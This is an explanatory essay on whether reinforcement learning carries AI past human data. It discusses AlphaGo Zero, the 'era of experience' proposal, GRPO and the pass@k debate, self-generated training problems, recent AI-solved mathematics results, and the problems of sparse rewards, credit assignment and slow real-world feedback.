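Go fits the pattern well. Early versions of AlphaGo trained on human experts' moves before learning from self-play, and AlphaGo Zero, published a year and a half after the match with Lee Sedol, used no human games. StarCraft fits less well because AlphaStar still needed human games late in its training. In Diplomacy, researchers dropped human games in 2021 but restored them in 2022.

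The difference seems to lie in what a learner can find out from its own early attempts. A game between two very weak Go players still has a winner, and searching a few moves ahead is enough to start telling good positions from bad ones. Two very weak StarCraft players also produce a winner, but they may never build an air force and so never learn what one is worth. In Diplomacy, the learner lacks information about other people, which it can't get by practicing alone. Hoogland's pattern is good evidence that imitation can be temporary, but whether it is in a given field depends on whether practice can supply what the human examples did.

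### The era of experience

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, thinks recursive self-improvement can go beyond learning from demonstrations in nearly every field. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), he and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern RL, argue that developers have used up most of the high-quality human data, which can't contain discoveries nobody has made. A fixed method of producing artificial data isn't enough either, they say, because a learner soon outgrows it. They conclude that the data has to improve as the learner does, as it did in AlphaGo Zero, and that data from a system's own experience improves in this way.

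The most important part of Silver and Sutton's argument is that rewards should be *grounded*, meaning that they measure what happens in the world after someone acts on an answer. Training on people's preferences is limited by what people can judge, and they usually judge an answer before anyone has acted on it. An expert reading a cake recipe can only guess whether the cake will be good, while someone who eats it knows. With grounded rewards, a health assistant could learn from its user's heart rate and sleep, and a system that designs materials could learn from measurements of their strength.

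A single measurement could be a poor guide to what someone wants, so Silver and Sutton propose making the reward adjustable. A user would state a goal, such as getting fitter, and a second network would learn which combination of measurements best reflects it, using the user's satisfaction as a check. People would still choose the goals, but whether an action had worked would depend on its effects in the world.

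They apply the same argument to reasoning. A system that learned to think from texts written 300 years ago would probably analyse physical problems using Newton's mechanics. To get beyond that, it would have to make predictions, act on them and notice when they fail. According to The Decoder's summary of the proposal, agents would learn to predict the consequences of their actions using simulations called world models, and would keep adapting for months or years instead of training once.

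This is a serious answer to the complaint that most fields have no verifier. A clinic can find out whether patients recover even if it can't prove that a treatment is right. But a grounded reward replaces only one of the things that AlphaZero had. It doesn't make patients recover faster or let a doctor treat the same patient 1,600 times. An accurate world model could simulate faster recoveries and repeated treatments, but it would have to be built first, and MuZero built its model from a supply of real games that medicine can't match. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that a new drug would still have to go through trials that can't be finished overnight, and suggest that this might act as a natural brake on self-improvement. They are therefore closer to the sceptics about how fast a loop could run outside a data centre than their optimism about experience might suggest.

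Silver and Sutton's leading example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that proves theorems in a formal language a computer can check. They report that it started from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and then generated around 100 million more. It still began with human data, though, and a proof checker is about as close to the rules of Go as a verifier can be.

Descendants of AlphaZero have had some success beyond games and mathematics. In 2023, DeepMind's AlphaDev treated writing short sorting routines as a single-player game, with rewards for correct output and speed. It learned without human examples and found routines fast enough for developers to adopt them in a standard C++ library. This counts in Silver and Sutton's favour because the result is useful outside games. But the task suits this kind of training, since a computer can run and time a short program in a fraction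 of a second. There is no comparable demonstration of their larger claim, about agents that learn over months from health records or sales figures.

### Ineffable Intelligence

Silver left DeepMind to pursue the idea. Fortune (2026) wrote that he is often considered one of the most dogmatic advocates of RL because he argues that only RL could create AI that surpasses human knowledge. His London company, Ineffable Intelligence, raised $1.1 billion in its first large funding round and was valued at $5 billion in April 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*). In June it chose Google Cloud to supply its computing (Stanciuc, 2026, *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*).

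Ineffable's plan goes further than AlphaProof did. Writing for Sequoia, an Ineffable investor, Huang and Lin say in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that the company will use no pre-training, imitation or human data. Its "superlearner" is supposed to discover everything from basic motor skills to new science by acting in an environment built to teach it. The plan therefore depends heavily on that environment. People had already written the rules of Go, but someone would have to build a world rich enough to lead a learner from moving its limbs to doing physics, and their choices would also bring in human knowledge.

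Huang and Lin support the plan by saying that removing human pre-training raised a Go system's rating from about 3,700 to over 5,000. The ratings are real, but the explanation is mostly wrong. AlphaGo Master used the same learning algorithm and network design as AlphaGo Zero, started from human games, and reached 4,858. Zero was rated only 327 points higher, out of a total rise of 1,446, and part of that gap may come from other differences, such as the handcrafted features that Master also used. The Go results show that a learner can do without human examples and end up somewhat stronger, but they don't show that human examples held the earlier program back.

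Ineffable has announced funding, staff and computing power, but so far no trained system, in games or any other field. In September 2026 it added six people it calls co-founders. Kahn reports that three of them, Chris Apps, Wojciech Czarnecki and Junhyuk Oh, had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, the StarCraft project that also tested an agent with no human games to learn from.

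## Has reinforcement learning carried language models past human data?

Ineffable wants to do without human data entirely. The leading labs are less radical and apply RL with verifiable rewards to models already trained on human text. Since 2025, researchers have debated whether this gives the models new abilities or only brings out what they had already learned from people.

### Learning from checked answers

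The standard method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. Older methods trained a second network to estimate how well the model should be doing. GRPO saves that expense by comparing the model's answers with one another, as *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) explains. Each round works like this:

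1. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem.
2. A checker gives each answer a reward *r*, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The training program works out each answer's advantage, which says how much better it did than the rest of the group:

   *A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

4. Training makes every token in an answer with a positive advantage more likely, and every token in an answer with a negative one less likely.

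Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The model becomes more likely to write the kind of reasoning that led to the right answers. Later in training, when seven of the eight are right, each right answer gets only +0.38 and the wrong one gets −2.65, so training mainly discourages that error. If all eight are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

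Two safeguards keep the model from changing too fast. One limits how far a single update can push the probability of any token, and the other penalises the model for drifting from an earlier copy of itself. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the formula is also biased, because dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to problems on which nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong.

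DeepSeek's R1-Zero model, presented in January 2025, went straight from pre-training to RL, with no expert solutions to copy. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated), its only rewards were for correct answers and for following a required format, and it began to stop and re-check its work without being told to. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports that its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The finished R1 model, which also learned from examples, scored 79.8%, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) notes that this is above the average human competitor's score.

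Researchers at Ant Group and several Chinese universities later did the same with a trillion-parameter model. Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) report in *Ring-Zero* that it reached 84.2% on the 2026 AIME after its first stage of RL and 92.5% after its second. They describe the training as free of human-annotated data. That is true of the reasoning, but the problems came with reference answers, and on the harder ones another language model judged whether an answer matched the reference. The model's reasoning also contained phrases such as "brain fart" and "wing it", which the researchers trace to internet forums in the pre-training data. RL evidently made the model much better at mathematics, but the model kept much of what it had learned from people.

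### New ability or old ability?

A model that fails a problem once may solve it on the hundredth try, so a single attempt is a poor guide to what it can do. Researchers therefore use pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, then

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

A model with a 1% chance per attempt has a 92% chance of at least one success in 256.

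RL can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256. In a hypothetical test with two problems, a model might solve the first on 5% of attempts and the second on 2% before RL. After RL, it solves the first on 90% of attempts and never solves the second. Its average success rate on a single attempt (pass@1) has risen from 3.5% to 45%, but the share of problems it can be expected to solve at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) has fallen from nearly 100% to 50%.

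Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning (RL) on mathematics, programming and image-based problems. The RL versions did better on one attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the original models caught up and then overtook them. On Minerva, a set of university-level problems, the original 32-billion-parameter model could solve about 9% more of the problems than its RL version when each had 128 attempts. In a separate training run, the single-attempt success rate on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts steadily fell.

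The original models might have been guessing, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On a set of school mathematics problems, the original model solved 25 that it usually got wrong, and for 24 of them at least one attempt contained valid reasoning. The same was true of 23 out of 25 for the RL model. The original model would also have been fairly likely to write the solutions that the RL model wrote. Yue and colleagues concluded that RL had made the model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but had taught it no new kinds of reasoning.

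They did extend the range of problems a model could solve by training it on solutions written by a stronger model. That is imitation learning, so in this comparison demonstrations added something that RL didn't. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, saw a similar contrast when they trained the same model on the same mathematics problems in both ways. On Minerva, the RL version scored higher with one attempt per problem (40.8% to 36.0%), but the version trained on worked solutions scored higher with 256 attempts (66.9% to 55.2%).

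This is probably because RL learns only from the model's own attempts. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that a model has no successful attempts to learn from on problems just beyond its reach. It argues that the model needs something else, such as a well-chosen sequence of problems, to start learning to solve them.

### The replies

Other researchers got different results with other models and tasks. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) reports that RL-trained models kept a lead of 13 to 30 percentage points over their originals even when both had up to 128 attempts. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter model followed Yue's pattern on AIME problems, but a 32-billion-parameter model stayed ahead of its original at every *k*. Both sizes improved on Zebra puzzles,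 a type of logic puzzle that is probably rarer in pre-training data than contest mathematics.

In the best-known reply, ProRL, NVIDIA researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with RL for an unusually long time and reported that it could then solve puzzles the original could not. Wu and colleagues, four of whom had also worked on ProRL, later gave the models up to 16,384 attempts at each of about 3,400 questions. The second version of ProRL solved 48 questions that the original never did, only 9 of them mathematical, and failed on 175 that the original had solved.

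Their results also depend heavily on *k*. On one graph-colouring task, ProRL was right 96% of the time with a single attempt and the original model 12%, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a task of counting animals' legs, ProRL scored 28% and the original 4% with one attempt, but with 1,024 attempts ProRL scored 30% and the original 40%. On a few other tasks, including a different graph-colouring one, ProRL was still ahead at the largest number of attempts tested. Long training therefore produced some new successes, but fewer than the number it lost.

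All of these models were trained on huge collections of web text, so nobody could be sure exactly what their training data contained. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by creating all the data themselves. They pre-trained small models on artificial word problems that took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations, and then applied RL with problems of various lengths. They counted an answer as right only if every step was right, to rule out lucky guesses.

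For problems of 2 to 10 operations, RL improved pass@1 but never pass@128. Practising on problems of 11 to 14 operations, which the model could solve only occasionally, raised pass@128, and the gain extended to problems of 15 to 20 operations that the model had almost never solved before. Practice on problems far too easy or far too hard for the model didn't have this effect. This explains much of the disagreement, because Yue and colleagues tested contest mathematics and programming, which pre-training covers thoroughly, whereas the gains in several of the replies came from less familiar puzzles.

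A second experiment by the same researchers found that RL could transfer a model's skills to a new setting, such as word problems about a school instead of a zoo, only if the pre-training data included a small number of demonstrations from that setting. When the setting made up none of the data, or only 0.1%, the transfer failed. At 1% it succeeded, even for problems of 20 operations when the model had seen only two-operation examples in that setting.

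Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, provide the clearest case of a model learning something it couldn't do before. They turned an old browser game about sorting robots into a miniature programming language that had never appeared online, and wrote new puzzles in it. A 4-billion-parameter model solved none of the test puzzles in one family, even with 128 attempts at each. The researchers first gave it partial credit for programs that passed some of their tests, then rewarded only complete solutions. The model solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles for about 450 training steps, after which its success rate rose sharply and ended at 100%.

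The model already knew how to program, so it wasn't learning from scratch. In their wider tests, Sun and colleagues also found that RL-trained models did fairly well on harder versions of familiar tasks and on new combinations of skills, but did badly on tasks that needed a different kind of solution, which is the category that matters most for discovery.

The trillion-parameter experiment falls between the two camps. Tang and colleagues found that pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept rising. They conclude that RL first discovers new solutions and then makes the model more reliable at producing them. They also call pre-trained knowledge a "rigid upper bound", arguing that RL can't invent a mathematical concept that is missing from the pre-training data. Their experiment doesn't test this, since they didn't remove any concepts from the data. Levelling off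 on a fixed set of contest problems is also weak evidence about harder ones.

### What many attempts can tell us

Comparisons at high *k* are a good way to show that a model already had an ability before RL. If the model wrote a valid solution once in 500 attempts before RL, then RL wasn't needed to produce that solution.

Comparisons that allow many attempts are less reliable when a model can guess the answer. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that picked numbers at random would have a 64% chance of finding the right one within 1,024 attempts and an over 99.9% chance within 8,192. Wu and colleagues report that the original model solved 93.3% of the 2024 AIME problems in 8,192 attempts, while ProRL solved only 83.3%. That gap may mostly reflect the original model spreading its wrong answers more widely. Programming tasks are much better evidence because a random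 program almost never passes a full set of tests. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern on those tasks.

High-*k* comparisons also can't show that a model was incapable of something. A language model gives every possible text some probability, so with enough attempts it would write any proof that fits within its length limit. Sun and colleagues' model failed 12,800 times in a row, but a model with a success rate of one in 10,000 could do the same. A finding that RL stays within what the original model could write therefore puts no limit on how original the results can be. The original model could also write a proof that no person has ever thought of, though with a probability too small to matter in practice.

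Whether RL adds new abilities or brings out existing ones matters less for tasks with many steps. If a research project takes 100 steps and each has to be right, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete it about once in 38,000 attempts. At 99% per step, it will succeed more than a third of the time. RL could therefore make a practically impossible task feasible just by making the model more reliable at steps it could already do.

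AlphaZero's training likewise made the network more likely to choose moves it could already find by searching. But AlphaZero played against itself, so its opponent improved as it did, whereas a language model that practises on a fixed set of problems eventually runs out of ones that are neither too easy nor too hard.

### Models that write their own problems

A language model can keep up the supply of suitable problems by writing them itself. In this kind of self-play, a proposer writes problems and a solver tries to answer them. Both are usually copies of the same model.

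Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Questioning Language Models*, gave a 3-billion-parameter model nothing but a topic, such as algebra word problems. The proposer wrote a problem and the solver answered it several times. With no answer key available, the researchers treated the most common answer as correct:

- The solver earned 1 for each attempt that matched the most common answer and 0 for any other.
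- The proposer earned 1 if some of the attempts agreed but not all of them. It earned 0 if they were all the same, which suggests that the problem was too easy, or all different, which suggests that it was too hard.

The proposer therefore had an incentive to write harder problems as the solver improved. It began with sums like 563 + 247 − 189 and within 20 steps was combining division, brackets and powers. For each programming problem, the proposer also wrote five tests, and the solver's reward was the share of tests its program passed.

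| Task | Before | After self-play | After rewarding only the format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit multiplication | 79.1% | 94.8% | 82.6% |
| Linear equations | 44.0% | 60.0% | 55.3% |
| Codeforces programming problems | 32.0% | 39.1% | – |

The last column shows results when the model was rewarded only for formatting its answers properly. This reward alone produced about 11 of the 16 points gained on linear equations, so much of the apparent improvement there was the model learning how to present an answer.

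Two better-known systems, Absolute Zero and R-Zero, also began with a pre-trained model and no human-written problems. In Absolute Zero, the proposer writes a short program and an input for it, and a code executor runs the program to find the output. The solver may then have to predict that output or find an input that produces it. Because the executor determines the correct answer, the model's wrong answers can't be accepted as correct.

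R-Zero set mathematics problems and trained its solver to give the majority answer, as in the algebra experiment. Its developers checked the majority answers against a stronger model's. As the problems got harder, the share that were right fell from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third. As with the chess models, a vote can't remove a mistake that the voters share, and a model's attempts are more likely to share one on a harder problem. In their survey of self-improvement research, Chen and colleagues observe that such training works very well where a program can check the answers, as in theorem proving. That success doesn't show how far a model can get by judging itself.

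These systems train without human-written problems or solutions, but they still start from a model pre-trained on human text. The proposer can write an algebra problem only because its pre-training data included thousands of them, and the solver's first attempts are good enough to learn from for the same reason. People also wrote the executor. So far, the gains have been on tasks that people, or ordinary software, could already do.

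Even so, the approach could matter a lot if it worked at a larger scale, because writing practice problems and graders takes a lot of expert labour. Participants in a LessWrong discussion with Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI on the forum, called automating this work "prosaic RSI". The idea is that a model could become superhuman at many tasks by writing its own training problems, even if the learning algorithm never became more general. This would be recursive in the same partial sense as AlphaGo Zero, because a better model would write better problems for the next round, but the human-written rule for turning rewards into new weights would not change.

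A model's failures can also supply new problems. In *Bootstrapping Task Spaces for Self-Improvement*, Jiang, Lupu and Bachrach (2026) saved a model's most informative unfinished attempts and gave them back to it as new starting points. The model learned to keep improving its answers for more rounds than it typically went through in training. They tested this on contest mathematics, tasks that require software tools, and machine-learning engineering. Machine-learning engineering is part of AI research, so success there could improve the methods used to train the next model.

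### Past the human record

The pass@*k* experiments compare a model with an earlier version of itself. Problems that no person had solved are a better test of whether AI has gone beyond human data.

In mathematics, reinforcement learning has clearly carried language models past human data. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a December 2026 LessWrong post by djbinder, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and checked the status of the top 100. Thirty-two had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of results from AI systems. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when no year had more than four. The answers to these problems can't have been in any model's training data.

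djbinder found that only a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems were counterexamples, which a system could find by trying huge numbers of cases. Counterexamples made up a quarter of the human results of the past decade.

An algorithm from October 2026 shows how far a result can depart from what people had written. It solves 3-SAT, a problem with *n* statements that can each be true or false and a set of conditions. Each condition involves three of the statements and requires, for instance, that A is true, or B is false, or C is true. The task is to determine whether some choice of true and false meets every condition. Trying all the combinations takes 2ⁿ steps. After decades of work, the best methods people had found took about 1.31ⁿ steps, which is far fewer, but 100 extra statements still multiply the work by roughly half a trillion.

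Most complexity theorists thought that the time needed to solve 3-SAT had to grow exponentially. The Exponential Time Hypothesis is the conjecture that, for some constant *c* greater than zero, no algorithm can solve every case of 3-SAT with *n* variables in 2ᶜⁿ steps. Many proofs that other problems are hard assume it. On October 16, an internal model from Anthropic's Claude family found the core of an algorithm that refutes it, with no human input. Anthropic published the result as *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. The title means that the exponent grows more slowly than *n*, so for any *c* greater than zero, the algorithm needs fewer than 2ᶜⁿ steps when *n* is large enough. Whether P equals NP is still open, because a 2^o(n) algorithm can still take more than polynomial time.

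OpenAI's AI also refuted the hypothesis. Its version came with a proof in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check, and other researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow described in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. The proof matters because running the algorithm on examples cannot show how it behaves as *n* grows without limit.

This result is hard to explain as imitation of the experts. Reproducing the prevailing view in the literature would have meant accepting the hypothesis, and averaging over many experts doesn't correct an assumption that nearly all of them share. The result also goes well beyond anything in the pass@*k* experiments, which used far smaller models and problems with known answers.

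The labs' systems combine pre-training, RL and a great deal of computation on each problem, and these results don't show how much RL contributed. A model without RL might have found the algorithm after an astronomical number of attempts, but nobody could have run that many or picked out the right one by hand.

In all of these successes, a wrong answer can be exposed without waiting for real-world events. A proof checker or an expert can go through an argument line by line. The system can use this checking to guide its work, and it gives other people a reason to believe the result.

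The systems also started with a great deal of human knowledge. People had posed the problems, decided which ones were important, and written the definitions, earlier theorems and proof checkers. In October 2026, OpenAI released a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined. A committee of outside experts accepted the proof but said, in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, that OpenAI hadn't properly credited the earlier human work on which the proof rests.

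## What do sparse rewards and long feedback cycles do to learning?

Most work is longer and messier than proving theorems, and harder to learn from. A learner may never stumble on a reward, may be unable to tell which of its actions led to one, or may have to wait months to learn whether it succeeded. Faster computers help a good deal with finding rewards and working out which actions led to them, but much less with long waits for results.

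### Finding any reward at all

Suppose a task has 50 steps and a learner earns a reward only if it gets all of them right. If it gets each step right with probability 0.8, it succeeds about once in 70,000 attempts (0.8⁵⁰). At 0.9 per step, it succeeds about once in 194 attempts.

If a learner starts from nothing on a 50-step task, and each step offers ten options with only one right, random choices succeed once in 10⁵⁰ attempts. No computer would ever produce a success to learn from. This is why developers find it hard to give up demonstrations. Copying people can get a learner to an 80% or 90% chance of getting each step right without a single reward, and going from 80% to 90% makes successes about 360 times more frequent.

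GRPO learns by comparing a group of answers to the same problem, so it learns nothing when every answer in the group fails. Even at a 1% success rate, more than 92% of groups of eight contain no success. At one success in 70,000, only about one group in 8,800 contains one.

Starting with shorter tasks can help. A learner that gets each step right 80% of the time completes a five-step task about a third of the time, and about 96% of groups of eight attempts contain both successes and failures. Once practice has raised its success rate to 95% per step, it completes the 50-step task about 8% of the time and can practise on that directly. This assumes that somebody can supply short tasks that teach the same skills as the long one, which is easier in arithmetic than in running a company, because running a company for a week doesn't teach all the skills needed to run it for a decade.

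Designers can also add rewards along the way, as OpenAI did for Dota. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed how to do this without changing which strategy is best. They replaced the reward *r* for each action with

*r*′ = *r* + γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

Here *s* and *s*′ are the situations before and after the action, Φ is the designer's estimate of how promising a situation is, and γ is a number no greater than 1 that makes later rewards count for less when it is below 1. If γ is 1, an agent that walks in a circle gains no bonus overall, because the bonuses on the way out cancel those on the way back.

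The formula speeds up learning only if Φ is a fair guide to progress, and someone has to write Φ. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2018) objects that shaping rewards takes heavy engineering for each new field. For example, Sony's designers rewarded their racing agent, GT Sophy, for progress around the track, but behind a fast opponent it learned to follow instead of overtaking, so they added a reward for passing. They could do this because they already knew what good racing looks like, whereas a designer who wants new scientific ideas knows much less about what to reward.

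Another remedy is to save promising situations and return to them. If the learner in the 50-step example could save its position after every correct step, it would need only about 63 single-step tries to finish. But it would have to know which steps were correct. Go-Explore, a method that Adrien Ecoffet and colleagues at Uber introduced in 2019, gets around this by saving situations that look new:

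1. Keep an archive of the different situations reached so far, with the actions that led to each.
2. Choose one, favouring those that the program has seldom visited.
3. Restore the game to that point and take random actions from there.
4. Add any new situations to the archive, and return to step 2.
5. Train a network to imitate the best sequences found, so that it can cope when the game varies.

The researchers tested this on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player has to climb ladders and avoid a skull before earning any points. An earlier DeepMind program had scored zero. Go-Explore averaged more than 43,000 points, nearly four times the previous best. The program found the demonstrations in step 5 through its own search, which replaced the human examples that are usually used.

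Step 3 requires an environment that a program can restore exactly to an earlier state. Software usually allows this, unlike a patient or a market, so AI research has an advantage. An agent can go back to a saved copy of its code or of a half-trained model.

### How many bits a result carries

As in self-play, the success rate also limits how much the learner can get from each attempt. If it succeeds with probability *p*, a pass/fail result carries on average

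*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

bits of information. At a success rate of 50% that is one bit. At 1% it is about 0.08 bits, because the learner could nearly always have guessed the result.

In 2025, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel each argued that RL is an inefficient way to learn. Ord focused on the length of each attempt. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, he estimates that pre-training supplies at most 16 bits of information per token early on and about 3 for most of the process. In RL, a model may write 10,000 tokens of reasoning before it finds out whether its answer was right, and an agent may write a million on a task that takes a person an hour or two. A pass/fail result carries at most one bit, so RL supplies at most a ten-thousandth of a bit per token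 for the reasoning and a millionth for the agent.

Patel focuses on the success rate *p*, the chance that a model produces the right answer. A model that sees the right answer learns −log₂ *p* bits, which is a lot when *p* is small, while a model that finds out only that it was wrong learns very little. If it would have guessed the right token once in 100,000 tries, seeing that token provides about 16.6 bits, while a pass/fail result provides about 0.0002 bits on average. Patel also assumes that each tenfold rise in the success rate takes about the same amount of computation. A model that starts at one in 100,000 would then spend most of its training in the range where it learns least from RL.

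Rare success and long attempts both reduce the information a model gets per token, and the two effects multiply. An attempt of 10,000 tokens with a 1% chance of success yields about 0.000008 bits per token, nearly 400,000 times less than Ord's figure for pre-training. Better pre-training or a good curriculum can reduce Patel's problem, rare success, by getting the model to the point where it starts to succeed. Ord's problem, the length of attempts, remains even at a 50% success rate and gets worse as developers move to longer tasks.

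Both writers acknowledge that neither calculation measures how useful the information is. Ord points out that much of what pre-training teaches has little value, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) uses this point to explain why RL often produces large gains within a few hundred training steps, and sometimes visible ones within ten, which would be strange if the number of bits were what mattered. It suggests that nearly all of the few bits RL supplies concern success at the task, whereas most of the bits in pre-training concern something else.

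The best evidence for this is that, according to the post, training a model to imitate its own successful attempts works worse than RL. By a simple count of bits, imitation should easily beat RL, because it gives the model something to learn from at every token. The post presents its explanation as speculative, but any account that relies on counting bits has to explain this result.

Patel is right, according to the same post, that RL works only on a model that already succeeds some of the time. In its account, RL can move a model a short distance in a very precise direction, which is enough to sharpen a skill but not to learn a language from scratch. Developers therefore add "mid-training", in which the model learns from data resembling the tasks it will later practise. The post calls exploration "strikingly far from solved" and describes two current plans for dealing with it, both of which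 rely on demonstrations. Developers can collect human data on every economically valuable task, or show the model enough examples of people exploring that it learns to explore.

Ord instead argues that RL succeeds by producing deep skill in a narrow range of tasks. DeepMind's Atari programs became superhuman at individual games, but training on one game usually made it harder to learn another. If that holds for language models, a self-improving loop that practises AI research would get very good at AI research but have to learn medicine almost from scratch. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* agrees that RL doesn't generalise far but doubts that pre-training does either. It argues that pre-trained models seem general because predicting text involves a huge range of tasks. On that view, RL could produce broad skills too, but only if models practised on a comparable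 range of tasks.

### Working out which action earned the reward

When a language model gets one reward at the end of a task, the reward doesn't show which steps helped. GRPO gives every token in a successful answer the same credit, including the tokens in a wrong turn that the model later corrected. Suppose one decision raises the chance of success from 50% to 51%. Detecting a difference that small takes roughly 40,000 attempts, half with each choice. AlphaZero generated that many chess games in about half a minute, but a firm that launched ten products a year would need 4,000 years to make that many attempts.

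Grading each step separately provides far more information than grading only the final result. In the 50-step task with a 0.8 chance of getting each step right, the result of a whole attempt carries about 0.00025 bits. Fifty separate verdicts carry about 36 bits in total and also show where the mistakes are. But step-by-step grading requires a judge that can tell a good step from a bad one before the outcome is known, and such a judge is hard to find. DeepSeek tried step-by-step rewards while developing R1 and gave them up, partly because it was hard to define a step and to judge whether it was correct. Steps are even harder to judge in research than in mathematics, since an experiment that seems to have been a waste of time may be the one that rules out a false idea.

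The learner can also train its own judge, by estimating how well things are likely to go from each situation. Temporal-difference learning does this by adjusting each estimate towards the next one:

*V*(*s*) ← *V*(*s*) + α[*r* + γ*V*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*)]

*V*(*s*) is the estimated future reward from situation *s*, and α controls the size of the adjustment. The quantity in square brackets can also be used to evaluate the latest action. If a chess program estimates its chance of winning at 60% before a move and 30% after the reply, it can treat the drop as evidence against the move without waiting for the game to end.

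However, estimates like these have to come from experience. A program that has never finished a game has no basis for valuing a position at 60%. The estimates also work less well for language models than their record in games would suggest. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* reports that developers have tried adding them and that simple methods like GRPO work better.

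People seem to have another way of learning from long projects. Patel observes that a founder whose company fails learns far more than the single bit that it failed, because she has seen how customers, employees and investors behaved along the way. RL that uses only the final outcome ignores nearly all of this. An agent that learned to predict what happens next could learn from every observation, with or without a reward.

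### Diamonds in Minecraft

Researchers have tried this in Minecraft, a video game in which players dig for materials and make tools from them. Random play almost never yields a diamond, because a player first has to cut wood, make a wooden pickaxe, use it to mine stone, find and smelt iron, make an iron pickaxe and then dig deep underground.

OpenAI's Video PreTraining (VPT), from 2022, relied on demonstrations. OpenAI paid people to play Minecraft while it recorded their keystrokes, then trained a model to infer keystrokes from video. It used that model to label tens of thousands of hours of gameplay from the web, and trained an agent to imitate the labelled gameplay. After further training with RL, the agent sometimes made a diamond pickaxe.

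Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, did without human play altogether. Their program, DreamerV3, was the first to collect diamonds from scratch with no human data and no curriculum. It works like this:

1. The agent plays the game and stores what it saw, what it did and what reward it got.
2. A world model learns from these records to predict what each action will lead to, in a compressed form, and what reward it will bring.
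3. Starting from stored situations, the agent practises inside the world model, in imagined sequences of 16 steps.
4. A second network, the critic, estimates the rewards that would follow after those 16 steps.
5. Training makes actions more likely if they turned out better than the critic expected, and the agent goes back to the game.

The world model in step 2 learns from every moment of play, including the long stretches without reward. The agent can then practise many times on situations it met only once.

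People still gave DreamerV3 some help by rewarding intermediate steps toward the diamond. The agent multiplies a reward by 0.997 for each step of delay, so a reward 1,000 steps away counts for about 5% of its value and one 20,000 steps away for practically nothing. A reward for the diamond alone could hardly have guided its first moves. But the task also awards a point for each of eleven earlier items, from a log to an iron pickaxe. DreamerV3 still had to discover how to get each item.

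*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) then trained an agent, Dreamer 4, without practice in the real game. Dreamer 4 learned a world model from recordings of people playing, copied the players' actions, and improved on them with RL inside the model. Obtaining diamonds takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, and Dreamer 4 succeeded in only a small share of episodes. It still did much better than the version of VPT that also learned only from recordings, using a hundredth of the data.

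This approach assumes the world model is accurate wherever the agent goes. Hafner and colleagues note that earlier models often got object interactions wrong, and an agent trained in such a model may learn tricks that fail in the real game. They chose to work from recordings because robots face a similar problem, where letting a half-trained robot try things out is slow and often unsafe.

DreamerV3 had no demonstrations but could play the game as much as it needed to, while Dreamer 4 started from human play and had no access to the game. A system trying to go beyond human knowledge in a field where practice is slow would have to learn without demonstrations and with little practice, which neither of these systems did.

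### When the clock is outside the computer

AlphaZero updated its network 700,000 times during nine hours of chess training. If each update had to wait for a three-month experiment, the same number would take 175,000 years. A more sample-efficient learner would need far fewer updates. But even a learner that extracted everything it could from each experiment could use the results to plan the next one only four times a year.

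Running experiments in parallel helps in some cases. A laboratory that tests 1,000 alloys at once can finish in three months, while testing them one at a time would take 250 years. Parallel trials also help with detecting small effects, since the 40,000 attempts needed to detect a one-point difference could run in three months with enough money and participants.

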